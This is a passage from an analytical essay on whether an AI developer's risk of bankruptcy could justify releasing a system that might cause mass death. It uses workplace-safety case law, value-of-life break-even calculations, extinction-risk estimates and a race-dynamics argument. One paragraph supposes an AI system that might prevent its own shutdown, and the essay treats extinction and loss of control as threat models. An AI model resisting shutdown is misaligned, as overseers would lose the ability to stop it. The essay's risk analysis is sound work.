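In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a new limit on asbestos dust, which had killed or disabled thousands of workers. The Secretary of Labor had decided to lower the limit from five fibres per millilitre of air to two, the level that the federal institute for workplace safety research had recommended, but had given employers about four years to comply. Trade unions sued, arguing that he shouldn't have considered employers' finances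 at all.

The court disagreed with the unions. It said Congress did not seem to have intended to protect employees "by putting their employers out of business". But the court thought a company's "economic demise" would be consistent with the Act if the company had neglected safety while its competitors improved, and now couldn't afford to catch up in time.

For example, suppose ten foundries each need a $2 million filter. Nine can pay, and the tenth would close because it has put off improvements for twenty years. The Secretary may require the filter. If only two of the ten could pay, he might have to allow more time, partly because the survivors would otherwise dominate the market. The court also let him consider whether imports or substitute products would drive the whole industry out of business.

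On asbestos, the court accepted that a four-year wait could be reasonable for industries that needed it, even though it couldn't rule out some additional disease. But it questioned the Secretary's decision to give every industry the same four years, since some could apparently have met the limit almost immediately, and told him to explain or reconsider the uniform date.

Seven years later, textile companies challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. They wanted the government to show that the limit's benefits were worth its cost. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to require this in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). According to the syllabus published by Justia, "feasible" in the law means "capable of being done", and Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it chose that word. The regulator had expected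 that a few marginal mills might close but the industry would remain profitable.

The decision also changed how officials dealt with individual employers. The federal commission that hears appeals against safety citations (OSHRC) used to weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether noise controls and similar measures were economically feasible. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), it recognised that the Supreme Court had ruled this out.

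The American test is stricter than the British one in some cases and more lenient in others. A British employer may refuse to install a filter that costs fifty times as much as the harm it prevents, while an American employer may have to install it if the industry can bear the expense. But an American industry can object that a standard would wipe it out, while a British industry has to argue about the cost of each measure.

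If American judges applied the feasibility test to frontier AI, a developer couldn't object to a safety rule just because the rule would bankrupt it. The rule would still be feasible if the developer's rivals could comply and stay in business. The developer would have a better argument if the whole industry faced ruin, as might happen if investors lost confidence in AI generally.

But one reason to care about an employer's survival applies to workplace safety and not to public safety. A weaver who breathes cotton dust at a mill also earns her living there. If the government closes the mill to protect her lungs, she loses her wages, so some concern for the mill is also concern for her. Most of the people an AI disaster would kill have never earned anything from the company responsible.

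### Reserve Mining

Reserve Mining ran a plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota, on the shore of Lake Superior. The plant crushed taconite, a low-grade iron ore, extracted the iron and washed about 67,000 tons of waste into the lake each day. The waste contained fibres that resembled asbestos, and some reached the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. About 200,000 people drew their water from the lake. The plant also released fibres into the air of Silver Bay.

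After a 139-day trial, Judge Miles Lord ordered Reserve to stop its discharge immediately, which meant closing the plant. He wrote that the discharge "threatens the lives of thousands". According to Time's *Pollution the classic case*, Reserve's chairman had offered on the last day to build a $172 million disposal system on land, but only if the federal government helped pay for it, and Lord called the offer "absurd".

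Reserve Mining's plant was closed for only two days before an appeals court suspended the trial judge's order. In the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974), the judges said that any "demonstrable danger to the public health" had to come first, but they doubted that anyone had demonstrated one. Asbestos was known to cause cancer in factory workers who inhaled large amounts of it, but no one knew whether it was dangerous to drink, or how much was safe to breathe. When scientists examined tissue from people who had drunk Duluth's water for at least fifteen years before they died, they found almost no fibres.

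In its full decision, *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit held that Reserve's discharges posed a potential threat to public health and that the company would have to stop them, but that the trial judge, Miles Lord, had been wrong to close the plant immediately.

The judges took the economic harm of closure seriously. In discussing remedies, they quoted an earlier finding that the company had invested more than $350 million and employed 3,367 people. It had built the villages where many of them lived, and its pellets made up about 12% of the country's iron ore production. The judges also found some merit in the miners' union's argument that long unemployment might harm families more certainly than drinking the water would.

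The court then compared "unpredictable health effects" with the "clearly predictable" consequences of closing the plant. The risk was "potential, not imminent or certain", and Reserve had said it was willing to spend $243 million to end the pollution. So the court gave it a reasonable time to move its waste onto land. If Minnesota and the company couldn't agree on a site, Reserve would have another year to close down. Reserve had to start reducing the fibres in the air immediately, because the evidence of harm from inhaling them was stronger.

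This case is probably the most useful precedent for an AI company that wants to rely on its economic importance. Like the danger of human extinction from AI, the danger in this case rested on a plausible theory rather than a record of deaths, and the court refused to close a major employer immediately over an unproven danger. An AI developer could also point out that the appeal judges found Lord's word "substantially" inadequate and wanted to know how likely the harm was.

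But the judges also considered how severe the harm could be. They described the possible consequences as serious, but even a cautious estimate of thousands of deaths is far below a million or 8 billion. Reserve had to make its operation safe or shut it, and the judges gave it time because the danger of waiting seemed small. For a company that hasn't yet released a dangerous product, the equivalent would be permission to stay open while it made the product safer. Reserve also wanted to continue what it had been doing since 1955, whereas the example firm wants to create a new danger.

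The judges worried about what closing Reserve Mining would do to workers, towns and the supply of iron, but they gave no separate weight to the company's own survival. Its solvency mattered less because it belonged to two large steel companies, Armco and Republic, which could afford the disposal system and which the court kept in the case as defendants.

The dumping continued for longer than the court had hoped. A decision summarised in ELR's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976) required it to end on 7 July 1977 unless the parties had settled their dispute about the new site. According to Resources' *Last milepost in the taconite case*, later rulings let it continue until the site was ready, which Reserve expected to be in 1980, about six years after Lord had tried to stop the dumping. Reserve went bankrupt in 1986, during a slump in the American steel industry, and another company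 later bought and reopened the plant.

### Ilva

The Ilva steelworks in Taranto, southern Italy, was once the largest in Europe. In 2012 a local judge seized its "hot area", where coke ovens and blast furnaces turned ore into iron. Court-appointed experts had attributed about 30 deaths a year in the city to industrial emissions. About 12,000 people worked for Ilva, in a region with few other large employers.

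The government responded with a law that let plants of strategic national importance keep operating for up to three years, even after a judge had seized them, if they followed a timetable for reducing pollution. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2013. Italy's constitution protects both health and work, and the court held that no fundamental right may become a "tyrant" that automatically overrides the others. Parliament could therefore let the plant keep running during the cleanup, as long as the company met the conditions.

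The court reached a different result in 2018. In 2015, molten metal had fatally burned a worker, Alessandro Morricella, at one of the blast furnaces. Prosecutors seized the furnace, but the government quickly passed a decree that allowed it to run for another year. The company only had to produce its own safety plan within 30 days and could use the furnace in the meantime, whereas in 2013 public authorities had set the conditions it had to meet. The Constitutional Court struck the decree down because it put continued production first and neglected the workers' health and lives.

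Meanwhile, governments kept extending the deadlines for the clean-up, from three years to more than ten. Residents of Taranto sued in Milan, and the court there asked the EU's Court of Justice whether European law allowed this. In June 2024, the Court of Justice ruled (case C-626/22) that authorities must assess the effects of a plant's pollution on human health when they review its permit. If the plant causes serious and significant danger to health, they may not keep extending the deadline and must suspend its operation.

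The Milan Court of Appeal acted on that ruling on 27 July 2026, giving the operators 90 days to suspend the hot area, according to SteelOrbis' *Milan Court of Appeal orders shutdown of hot area of former Ilva* (2026). They could restart it only after removing all the asbestos and bringing fine dust within safe limits. The claimants included members of a parents' association and a child with a rare genetic mutation, as UA.News' *Italy court rejects appeals over Taranto furnace shutdown* reports.

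On 5 October, the judges refused the operators' request for a delay. Il Foglio's *Without a plan that is compatible with health* (2026) quotes them as saying that "the protection of the right to health must in any case take precedence", even if the blast furnaces had to close. The article estimates that about 2,500 people in related businesses could lose their jobs. The government issued a decree to keep the furnaces warm until December, but on 29 October the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, rejected the operators' appeals. All the blast furnaces had stopped by 6 November, according to il Giornale's *L’ex Ilva al tramonto, spenti tutti gli altiforni* (2026).

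Prosecutors at the Court of Cassation argued that the Milan court had not based its order on a concrete assessment of the health risk, according to WLTV's *Ex Ilva Taranto* (2026). An Armenian news report, mitk.am's *Իտալական «Ilva»-ի պողպատաձուլական ճգնաժամը* (2026), quotes the head of Italy's steel federation, Antonio Gozzi, who complained that a plant with an environmental permit used to be allowed to operate and asked what else a company needs if a permit is no longer enough. His complaint is fair, since an owner who can't know the rules in advance will struggle to invest in meeting them, but the permit in this case had kept changing to suit the plant.

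By then the business facing the order was already in financial trouble. The government had put the operating company, Acciaierie d'Italia, into a state-run insolvency procedure in 2024. WLTV reports that the group lost €551.5 million in the first half of 2026 and owed €8.48 billion. Il Foglio's *Amidst competitions and games, the closure of Ilva in Taranto* (2026) reports that the European Commission had said it would authorise no more state loans after the latest €400 million. The plant was also running out of ore, because nobody had ordered any since July.

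Governments kept Ilva's furnaces running through several changes of ownership and insolvency because they wanted to save the jobs and the steel. Hardly anyone in the dispute argued that the company itself deserved to survive. Governments were trying to prevent social losses, which are the kind of harm a necessity plea ought to rely on. Those losses were real, as about 8,600 workers depend on state wage support, mitk.am reports, and in late November thousands of contractors' employees were still waiting for theirs, according to Avvenire's *A Taranto l’indotto resta in bilico. Jindal «raddoppia» l’offerta Ilva* (2026).

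Part of the steelworks may survive. Avvenire reports that two groups want to buy it and install electric furnaces, which don't need coke ovens. The Indian company Jindal expects to employ about 4,500 people by 2036, while the Italian company Arvedi estimates between 4,000 and 5,200 and would start its first furnace in 2030. For now, only one rolling mill is working, using steel made elsewhere.

If emissions had kept killing 30 people a year during the fourteen years between the first seizure and the shutdown, about 420 people would have died. The true number is probably lower, because the plant made much less steel in its later years and some of the clean-up was done. But it is hard to believe that it was zero, and Italian politicians, and for a time judges, let the plant continue even though they knew about the danger.

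### Where jobs and plants have counted

The law takes a firm's economic troubles into account even when people's lives are at stake. American officials gave asbestos users more time to comply, and Reserve and Ilva both kept operating for years after a judge tried to stop them. In each case, the authorities accepted a risk of additional deaths partly to protect jobs and production.

| | Weight given to one firm's survival | Weight given to wider economic harm | How the danger arises |
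|---|---|---|---|
| British safety law | None | Very little, beyond the cost to the firm | Often a sudden accident |
| American workplace law | None if the industry can comply | High if the industry would collapse | Disease after years of exposure |
| Reserve Mining | None separately | Enough to refuse immediate closure | Possible cancer, decades later |
| Ilva | None separately | High in 2013, low by 2026 | Illness from continuing pollution |

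The firms that got help could usually point to other people's losses. These methods give little support to a company that argues mainly that it will cease to exist. The one exception is the British concession for a business that could operate in no other way, and even that depends on the nature of the business rather than on how close it is to bankruptcy.

The help was also temporary. Asbestos users eventually had to meet the lower limit, and Reserve had to build its disposal site. A steelworks that pollutes for one more year does roughly one more year's worth of harm, so a judge who allows a short delay can still prevent most of the danger. This reasoning is weaker for asbestos, because nobody can remove the fibres from a worker's lungs, and cancer can appear decades after exposure. Short delays can also easily grow, as at Ilva, where three years became fourteen. Even so, regulators who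 changed their minds could still prevent some of the harm.

A limit on how long a product may stay on sale does no good if the product causes a sudden disaster that kills a million people on the first day. The closest of these examples is therefore the British chemical plant, which will probably never explode but could kill 20 people in a moment. Regulators there disregard the owner's lack of money and give extra weight to the number of people who could die together.

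Even this example differs greatly from the gamble with 8 billion lives. HSE's calculation assumes that society will survive to benefit from the money an owner didn't spend on safety. British officials designed the rule for pits and factories, and it gives no basis for judging whether a factor of 10 is high enough when everyone could die.

A few AI dangers may be more like pollution. If a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice than a doctor, the harm builds up over months, and the developer can correct the chatbot. The developer can also withdraw the model, unless the company has already published it for anyone to download. A failing company whose product can be corrected and withdrawn could reasonably ask for what Reserve got, a limited time to fix the problem under supervision. It would have to show that somebody would notice the danger early enough to switch the system off, and that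 the system would not prevent the shutdown.

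## How large a risk a firm's failure could offset: a calculation

British safety officials disregard an owner's lack of money, and American judges ask whether the industry, rather than the firm, can survive. Suppose these rules are too harsh, and that Norcross is right that enough lost money can outweigh a death even if each investor loses very little. To work out how likely a disaster would have to be before the release did more harm than the example firm's liquidation, we need to put money and deaths on the same scale.

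### The price of a small risk

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether to straighten a dangerous bend in a road. They base the price on what people accept for taking such risks themselves. Suppose 10,000 roofers each take a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying this year, and each wants an extra $1,000 for it. Together they receive $10 million, and the added risk kills one of them on average. Economists call that $10 million the "value of a statistical life", although no roofer agreed to die for that sum.

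The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current American figure at $14.2 million. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. In Britain, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000, or about $3 million. Three-quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for things like lost output and healthcare. The American figure is nearly five times the British one, which mainly shows how rough these figures are, not that American lives matter more. A round $10 million lies between them.

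### The break-even probability

The expected harm of a release is the probability of disaster, times the number of deaths, times the value of a statistical life. The harm of not releasing is the social loss from the firm's failure. The two are equal when

break-even probability = social loss ÷ (deaths in the disaster × value of a statistical life)

If the true risk is higher than this, the release does more harm than the liquidation. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for judging public projects, calls similar thresholds "switching values". The threshold is useful because we can calculate it without knowing the true risk, and then ask whether the risk is likely to be below it.

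A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion. If the example firm's whole $2 trillion counts as a loss, its failure could offset at most a 20% risk of those deaths. Eight billion deaths come to $80,000 trillion, so the largest risk it could offset falls to 1 in 40,000.

The full $2 trillion overstates the loss to society, because rivals would pick up many of a failed firm's customers, staff and machines. The table therefore also shows results for a loss of only a fifth of that, $400 billion. It then adds a disproportion factor of 10, the multiple that British inspectors use for grave dangers, which works against the firm by counting each expected death ten times. The last row leaves out money and counts only the deaths that might follow from the layoffs, rounded to 50.

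| What counts | Break-even if a million would die | Break-even if 8 billion would die |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's whole value, $2 trillion | 20% | 1 in 40,000 |
| A fifth of its value, $400 billion | 4% | 1 in 200,000 |
| A fifth of its value, with a disproportion factor of 10 | 0.4% | 1 in 2 million |
| Only deaths, with 50 from job losses | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 160 million |

The firm's actual risk is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If everyone would die, that exceeds the limit in every row, from four times the limit in the top row to 16,000 times in the bottom one. The limit in the top row depends heavily on the price put on a life. At the British $3 million, it rises to 1 in 12,000, and the firm's risk is only slightly too high. At the American $14.2 million, the limit falls to about 1 in 57,000.

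If a million people would die, the plain method (top row) favours the firm. The firm could take 2,000 times its actual risk before that method counted against it, or 40 times with the disproportion factor. The firm fails the test only when we leave money out.

### Why a million deaths come out so cheap

At $10 million each, 100 expected deaths cost $1 billion, which is less than almost any estimate of the damage from a $2 trillion liquidation. On the assumptions used earlier, the staff's lost earnings alone would come to about $2.2 billion, so without a disproportion factor the firm could win the argument without counting its shareholders' losses.

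Suppose the firm had to buy everyone's permission at the roofers' rate. If its disaster would kill a million people at random from around the world, each person's risk is 1 in 80 million and the price is 12.5 cents, so the firm could pay everybody on Earth for $1 billion. If the disaster would kill us all, each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 and the price is $1,000. The total would be $8 trillion, four times what the firm is worth.

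The firm isn't offering anyone the 12.5 cents, though many people might accept it. The roofers could turn the job down, and they got their $1,000 whether or not they fell. The calculation takes a price from a bargain that people entered freely and applies it to a risk that the firm imposes on others without paying them. Anyone who thinks consent matters should want a higher price, though it is hard to say how much higher. In the million-person version, the price would have to be 400 times as high to stop the firm if the social loss is $400 billion.

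The formula also treats a probability of 20% as different from one of 0.01% only in size. It implies that a firm worth $10 trillion could kill a million people for *certain* and break even. Hardly anyone accepts that, even among people who are happy to price the risk of a road bend with the same formula. So the method must fail somewhere between a small risk and a certainty, and a firm that relies on it should have to show that its own risk is small enough for the method to work.

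A firm that counted only its own costs would accept an even larger risk. HSE attributes to employers only £111,200 of the £2,264,000 cost of a workplace death, about 5%. If the example firm likewise counted only 5% of $10 million for each death, it would count a million deaths as a $500 billion loss, and would choose the certainty of those deaths over its own liquidation.

Some physicists had calculated upper limits on the chance that an experiment would destroy the world. The limits looked negligible until one multiplied them by the world's population to get an expected number of deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that if it would be unacceptable for an experiment to kill that many people for certain, the gamble is unacceptable too, because a risk-averse society would, if anything, rather lose a known number of people than run a small risk of losing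 everyone.

Under this test, we ask whether the example firm could release a product that was certain to kill 100 strangers. Most people would say no, even for $2 trillion, and if they are right, the firm may not release the product that might kill a million people either. However, the test depends on the strangers' deaths being unacceptable when they are certain, and we accept road traffic even though it is certain to kill people. The test also assumes that risking deaths is at least as bad as causing the expected number for certain, which Otsuka would deny. It is more convincing against a release that could kill everyone, since the expected number is then 800,000, and few people would let any company kill that many for certain.

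### Where the price doesn't fit

*The Green Book 2026* warns civil servants not to treat the figure they use for preventing a death as the value of a life. The figure applies only to small changes in people's risk of death, and the manual says it isn't meant for emergencies or rescues. Rescuers don't stop digging for trapped miners when the cost reaches $10 million per miner. A roofer who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might refuse any sum for certain death, because he wouldn't live to use the money.

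Whether this matters to the firm depends partly on who the victims would be. At the 20% threshold, if the million victims were drawn at random from the whole world, each person would have faced a 1 in 40,000 risk of death, which is small enough for the price to make sense. But if the victims were the residents of one city, everyone there would have faced a 1 in 5 risk. No one has a reliable price for a risk that large, so in that case the 20% in the table is little more than the result of a calculation.

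Even if the disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk is still only 1 in 10,000, about the same as the roofers'. But adding those risks up is difficult, because when one roofer dies, his family can use his savings and other roofers can finish the job, whereas if everyone dies, no one is left to do either. The $80,000 trillion in the calculation is roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year, so no one could ever pay it. The figure is best read as a way of counting deaths rather than as a sum of money.

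HSE has sometimes adjusted the value it places on preventing a death according to how people die. Its checklist for inspectors doubled that value for deaths from cancer. If deaths in a global disaster also counted double, all the thresholds that use money would halve, but the plain method would still fail to protect the victims in the million-person case.

Richard Posner, an American judge, instead used a lower value, $50,000 per life, when he considered whether a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, because the risk was so tiny. At that value, the example firm could take a 1 in 200 chance of killing everyone. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about whether a court could halt such an experiment, objects that a life is worth the same however unlikely its loss is. It uses a standard $5 million, which would lower the firm's threshold to 1 in 20,000.

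Posner may be right that people pay very little to avoid extremely small risks. But that may be because they can't picture such risks, which is a poor reason to value their lives at 1/200 of the usual price. His discount doesn't fit the example firm anyway, because people do pay to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000.

The table also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. *The Black Hole Case* offers a way to include them: multiply its value for a year of life, $129,000, by the world's population and by the number of years the Earth has left. If humanity would otherwise last just 1,000 more years at its present size, the loss would be about a million trillion dollars, and the example firm's threshold would fall from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 500,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 500 million.

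Philosophers disagree about whether we should count people who might never exist. The firm fails the 8-billion-person version of the calculation even if we don't count them. Counting them hardly changes the million-person version, since the human race would go on.

### When the bankruptcy is only likely

The example firm knows that it will fail without the release and survive with it, but a real board would have to guess. Suppose it thinks the company has a 60% chance of failing if it holds the product back and a 40% chance if it goes ahead. The release then lowers the chance of failure by 20 percentage points instead of 100, so every threshold in the table shrinks to a fifth of its size, including the last row's if we treat the layoffs in the same way. The 20% becomes 4%, the 1 in 40,000 becomes 1 in 200,000, and the strictest money threshold, with the disproportion factor, becomes 1 in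 10 million.

A release may also keep the company open only briefly. If the company would need to take a similar risk every year to stay open, it should compare the combined risk of all those releases with the value of staying open, because no single release would be enough to save it.

The Treasury's rules would reduce the loss further. *The Green Book 2026* tells officials to assume that a new project adds nothing to national employment, because anyone who takes a job on it leaves another job. Exceptions for particular local economies need compelling evidence. By the same reasoning, an official would be reluctant to count 5,000 skilled jobs at a failing AI company as 5,000 jobs lost to the country.

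The manual also allows officials to give a pound more weight if it goes to a poor household. They divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. For people with four times the median income, each pound would count as about 16p. If the example firm's investors were that rich on average, their $2 trillion would count as roughly $330 billion. This is close to the $400 billion in the table, though for a different reason. A pension fund's members would get a much higher weight.

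### Spending that costs a life

The firm can best avoid all these doubts by asking how many people die when a society gets poorer, instead of putting a price on lives. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, estimates how much a safety rule can cost per life saved before it causes more deaths than it prevents.

They start from how households spend money. Suppose households spend about 10 cents of each extra dollar on health, and this spending saves one life for every $10 million. If a rule costs households $100 million, they cut their health spending by $10 million, and one person dies. The method essentially divides the value of a statistical life by the share of extra income spent on health. The pair's later article, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, puts the cost that leads to one death at between $83.1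 million and $133.8 million in 2019, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

At the midpoint, a loss of $2 trillion would lead to about 18,400 deaths, far more than the 50 in the table's last row. The threshold would be 1.8% for a disaster that killed a million people and about 1 in 430,000 for one that killed everyone. If only $400 billion were lost, the thresholds would be about 0.4% and 1 in 2.2 million. So the firm would win the smaller case without appealing to the value of money for its own sake, since it would need a social loss of only about $11 billion.

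This is a better argument than pointing to the share price, but the evidence for the rate is weak. Studies that compare incomes and death rates directly estimate one death for every $8 million to $26 million lost, a much smaller sum. Broughel and Viscusi distrust these studies because illness also makes people poorer, so some of the apparent effect of income on death is really the effect of illness on income. Even at those rates, losing $2 trillion would lead to between 77,000 and 250,000 deaths, fewer than the 800,000 expected from the larger gamble.

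Other evidence suggests that the effect could be smaller than they think. One study found that deaths fell by 2% in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened and brought in money. Of two studies of Swedish lottery players, one found that winners were less likely to die, but the other found no effect on adult mortality. Finkelstein and colleagues showed that deaths fell in the American recession of 2007–2009. Broughel and Viscusi reply that the damage may take years to appear and may fall mainly on children.

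The rate also describes costs that fall on ordinary households. An investor with $50 million who loses a tenth of it can probably still afford the same medical care. And if some of the firm's value passes to its rivals, their owners get richer, which on this theory makes them healthier.

American officials used this argument in 1992, when the White House budget office delayed a proposed limit on air contaminants in construction and shipping work, arguing that the expense might cause more deaths than the limit prevented. The decision caused an uproar, two of the office's analysts had to testify before Congress, and government auditors criticised them for treating a correlation as a cause. Broughel and Viscusi think the critics misunderstood the method. They may be right, but a company that used the method to justify a risk of mass death could expect harsher criticism than the budget office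 got.

### What the whole world might risk for growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In papers from 2024 and 2025, he treats advanced AI as a single gamble that either makes people far richer or kills everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) builds on his work and adds dangers that appear later.

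Their model has a planner who cares about the welfare of everyone and gives extinction a score of zero. Suppose that life without advanced AI scores 100 and life with well-behaved AI scores 100.28. The planner will then accept a risk of up to 0.28%, because a 99.72% chance of 100.28 is worth about 100. That is in fact their result for immediate extinction in the central case, where consumption grows by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. (One sentence in the paper has 0.0028%, which appears to be a misplaced decimal point.)

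The planner cares so little about such spectacular growth because a second car adds less to life than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing. In the central case, extra consumption loses its value so quickly that wellbeing has a ceiling, however rich people become, whereas extinction takes away nearly everything. If wellbeing has no ceiling and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, the planner will accept a 45% chance of killing everyone. If extra consumption loses its value faster than in the central case, the limit is about 1 in 87,000. Jones had already found that the answer depended on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

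A range from 45% to 1 in 87,000 is too wide to settle any real dispute. The central case has some support, since Growiec and Prettner take its rate from studies of how people behave towards risk, but those studies concern ordinary sums of money. The discount rate is even harder to defend, because with the same settings the planner would accept *certain* extinction as long as it came at least about 196 years after AI took over. Most people would want to consider the views of those alive shortly before then.

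The planner would also get much more in return for the 0.28% risk than the example firm can offer, since consumption would double every two or three years for as long as anyone was alive. If saving the firm made that future one percentage point more likely, it would justify about a hundredth of that risk, or 1 in 36,000. The firm's risk is more than three times as large. If rivals could produce the same growth without the firm, saving it would justify almost no risk.

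### What people say the risk is

These thresholds matter only in comparison with the actual danger, which nobody has measured. People have estimated it, and some of their estimates are far above any of the thresholds for universal death. These estimates are of how large people expect the risk to be, whereas Aaronson's Faust parameter is the risk he would accept.

| Who | When | What they were estimating | Estimate |
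|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk | Interviews, mostly undated | "Doom" from AI | About 10–25% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | AI's share of the risk of human extinction by 2100 | About 10% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | March 2026 | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| "Superforecasters" | Undated | "Doom" from AI | 0.38% |
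| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |

All but the last row come from Growiec and Prettner. They took the individual estimates from a list on a website run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, so the list is unlikely to be a fair sample. Other estimates on it range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). It is often unclear what the speaker meant by doom or what period the estimate covers. Still, it is striking that three men who run AI companies have given estimates of 10% or more and kept building AI.

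The experts' 21.5% comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed the same people three times, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds, and asked them to suppose that nobody took any new precautions. The 21.5% can't be read as a chance of mass death, because "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. Even the liquidation of the example firm might count. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion also implies a value of $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the value in the table. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent.

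A larger problem is that nearly all these estimates concern AI as a whole. At $10 million a life, a 10% risk from every AI system ever built comes to $8,000 trillion. It would be unfair to compare that with the $2 trillion value of one firm rather than with all the benefits AI might bring the world.

To get a figure for one release, we have to divide up the total. If a 10% risk of extinction were spread evenly over 1,000 releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 9,500. That is almost the same as the example firm's risk, and more than four times the most generous threshold for universal death. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were spread the same way, each release would carry a risk of about 1 in 260,000, which would satisfy the first two rows of the table but not the disproportion factor.

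The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, though, and most of it presumably comes from the few most capable systems. If half of the superforecasters' total fell on ten releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 5,300. A frontier developer can't easily deny that its own release is one of the ten, because it will have told its investors that the new system is more capable than anything else on the market.

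## The claim that a careful firm's failure would endanger the public

A developer can admit that its next release might kill people and still argue that the world would be more dangerous if the company failed. Its customers, computer chips and influence may then pass to rivals that take fewer precautions.

Suppose an island has two ferry companies. One checks its lifeboats and stays in port during storms, while the other overloads its boats. The careful company's bank will close it down unless it makes one lucrative crossing in bad weather. If it closes, the islanders will have to travel on the overloaded boats. The careful company can argue that it is risking some people's lives to protect others, which is a much better defense than needing the fare money.

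### What drops out of the plea

When lives are at stake on both sides, nobody has to decide whether many small financial losses can outweigh a death, or what price to put on a life. Hurka's rule against justifying killing by economic goods no longer applies. This kind of harm would qualify even under the Italian code, which requires a present danger of serious harm to a person, but a danger that rivals might create later is hard to call present.

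The investors' loss is also irrelevant to this argument. Suppose an equally careful company buys the failed company's ferries for next to nothing and keeps the crews. The shareholders lose everything, but the islanders are as safe as before, so the old company had no good reason to sail in the storm. Now suppose instead that a donor repays the shareholders in full but nobody takes over the ferries. The investors lose nothing, but the islanders still end up on the overloaded boats. On this argument, insolvency matters only because it would endanger the public, so the comparison should include neither the example firm's $2 trillion nor any value the firm may have as an institution.

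### When the release is the lesser harm

The release is the lesser harm only if the total risk to the public is lower with the firm alive and its system released than with the firm gone. In symbols:

firm's own risk + rivals' risk if it survives < rivals' risk if it fails

(Adding probabilities like this is accurate enough when they are small.)

The example firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance, or 10 in 100,000, of causing the disaster. Suppose that if it fails, its rivals together have a 100 in 100,000 chance of causing the same disaster. The table shows three ways its survival could affect those rivals. The numbers are invented.

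| | Firm gone | Firm survives, rivals slightly safer | Firm survives, rivals much safer | Firm survives, rivals race harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's risk per 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rivals' risk per 100,000 | 100 | 96 | 70 | 110 |
| Total per 100,000 | 100 | 106 | 80 | 120 |
| Expected deaths if a million would die | 1,000 | 1,060 | 800 | 1,200 |

If the firm makes its rivals only slightly safer, it removes less danger than it adds, so the release does more harm than the liquidation. If it makes them much safer, its survival saves 200 expected lives. With 8 billion potential victims, every figure in the last row is 8,000 times as large, but the order stays the same.

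To pass the test, the firm must cut its rivals' risk by more than 10%. If the rivals' risk were ten times higher, a cut of just over 1% would be enough. If their risk were below 1 in 10,000, the firm would fail even if it made them perfectly safe. A firm that wants to make this plea therefore has a reason to describe its rivals as very dangerous.

The required cut in the risk from rivals is also larger if the release might not save the firm. Suppose, as before, that the release lowers the chance of failure by only 20 percentage points. The public then gets, on average, a fifth of the benefit of the firm's survival, so survival would have to cut that risk by more than half.

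Even a firm that passes may not have done enough. In the favourable case, its own system accounts for 100 expected deaths, and its influence prevents 300 that other companies would have caused. If we accept Hurka's principle that the harm an act directly causes weighs more than the benefits it produces, each of the 100 deaths should count for more than each of the 300 prevented. The release is still the lesser harm if they count double, but not if they count four times as much.

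### The claim as developers make it

In September 2023 Anthropic published voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of the rules that took effect on 24 February 2026.

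Anthropic's reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was a "collective action problem". If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive likewise told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

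Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. It promises no delay if even one close competitor is careless. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

The policy concerns a company that pauses and falls behind, not one that goes bankrupt. But if falling behind makes the world less safe, going bankrupt presumably does too. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the prospectus that warns about faster competitors also claims that AI must become more powerful to become safer, and acknowledges that more capable systems bring more scope for misuse and loss of control.

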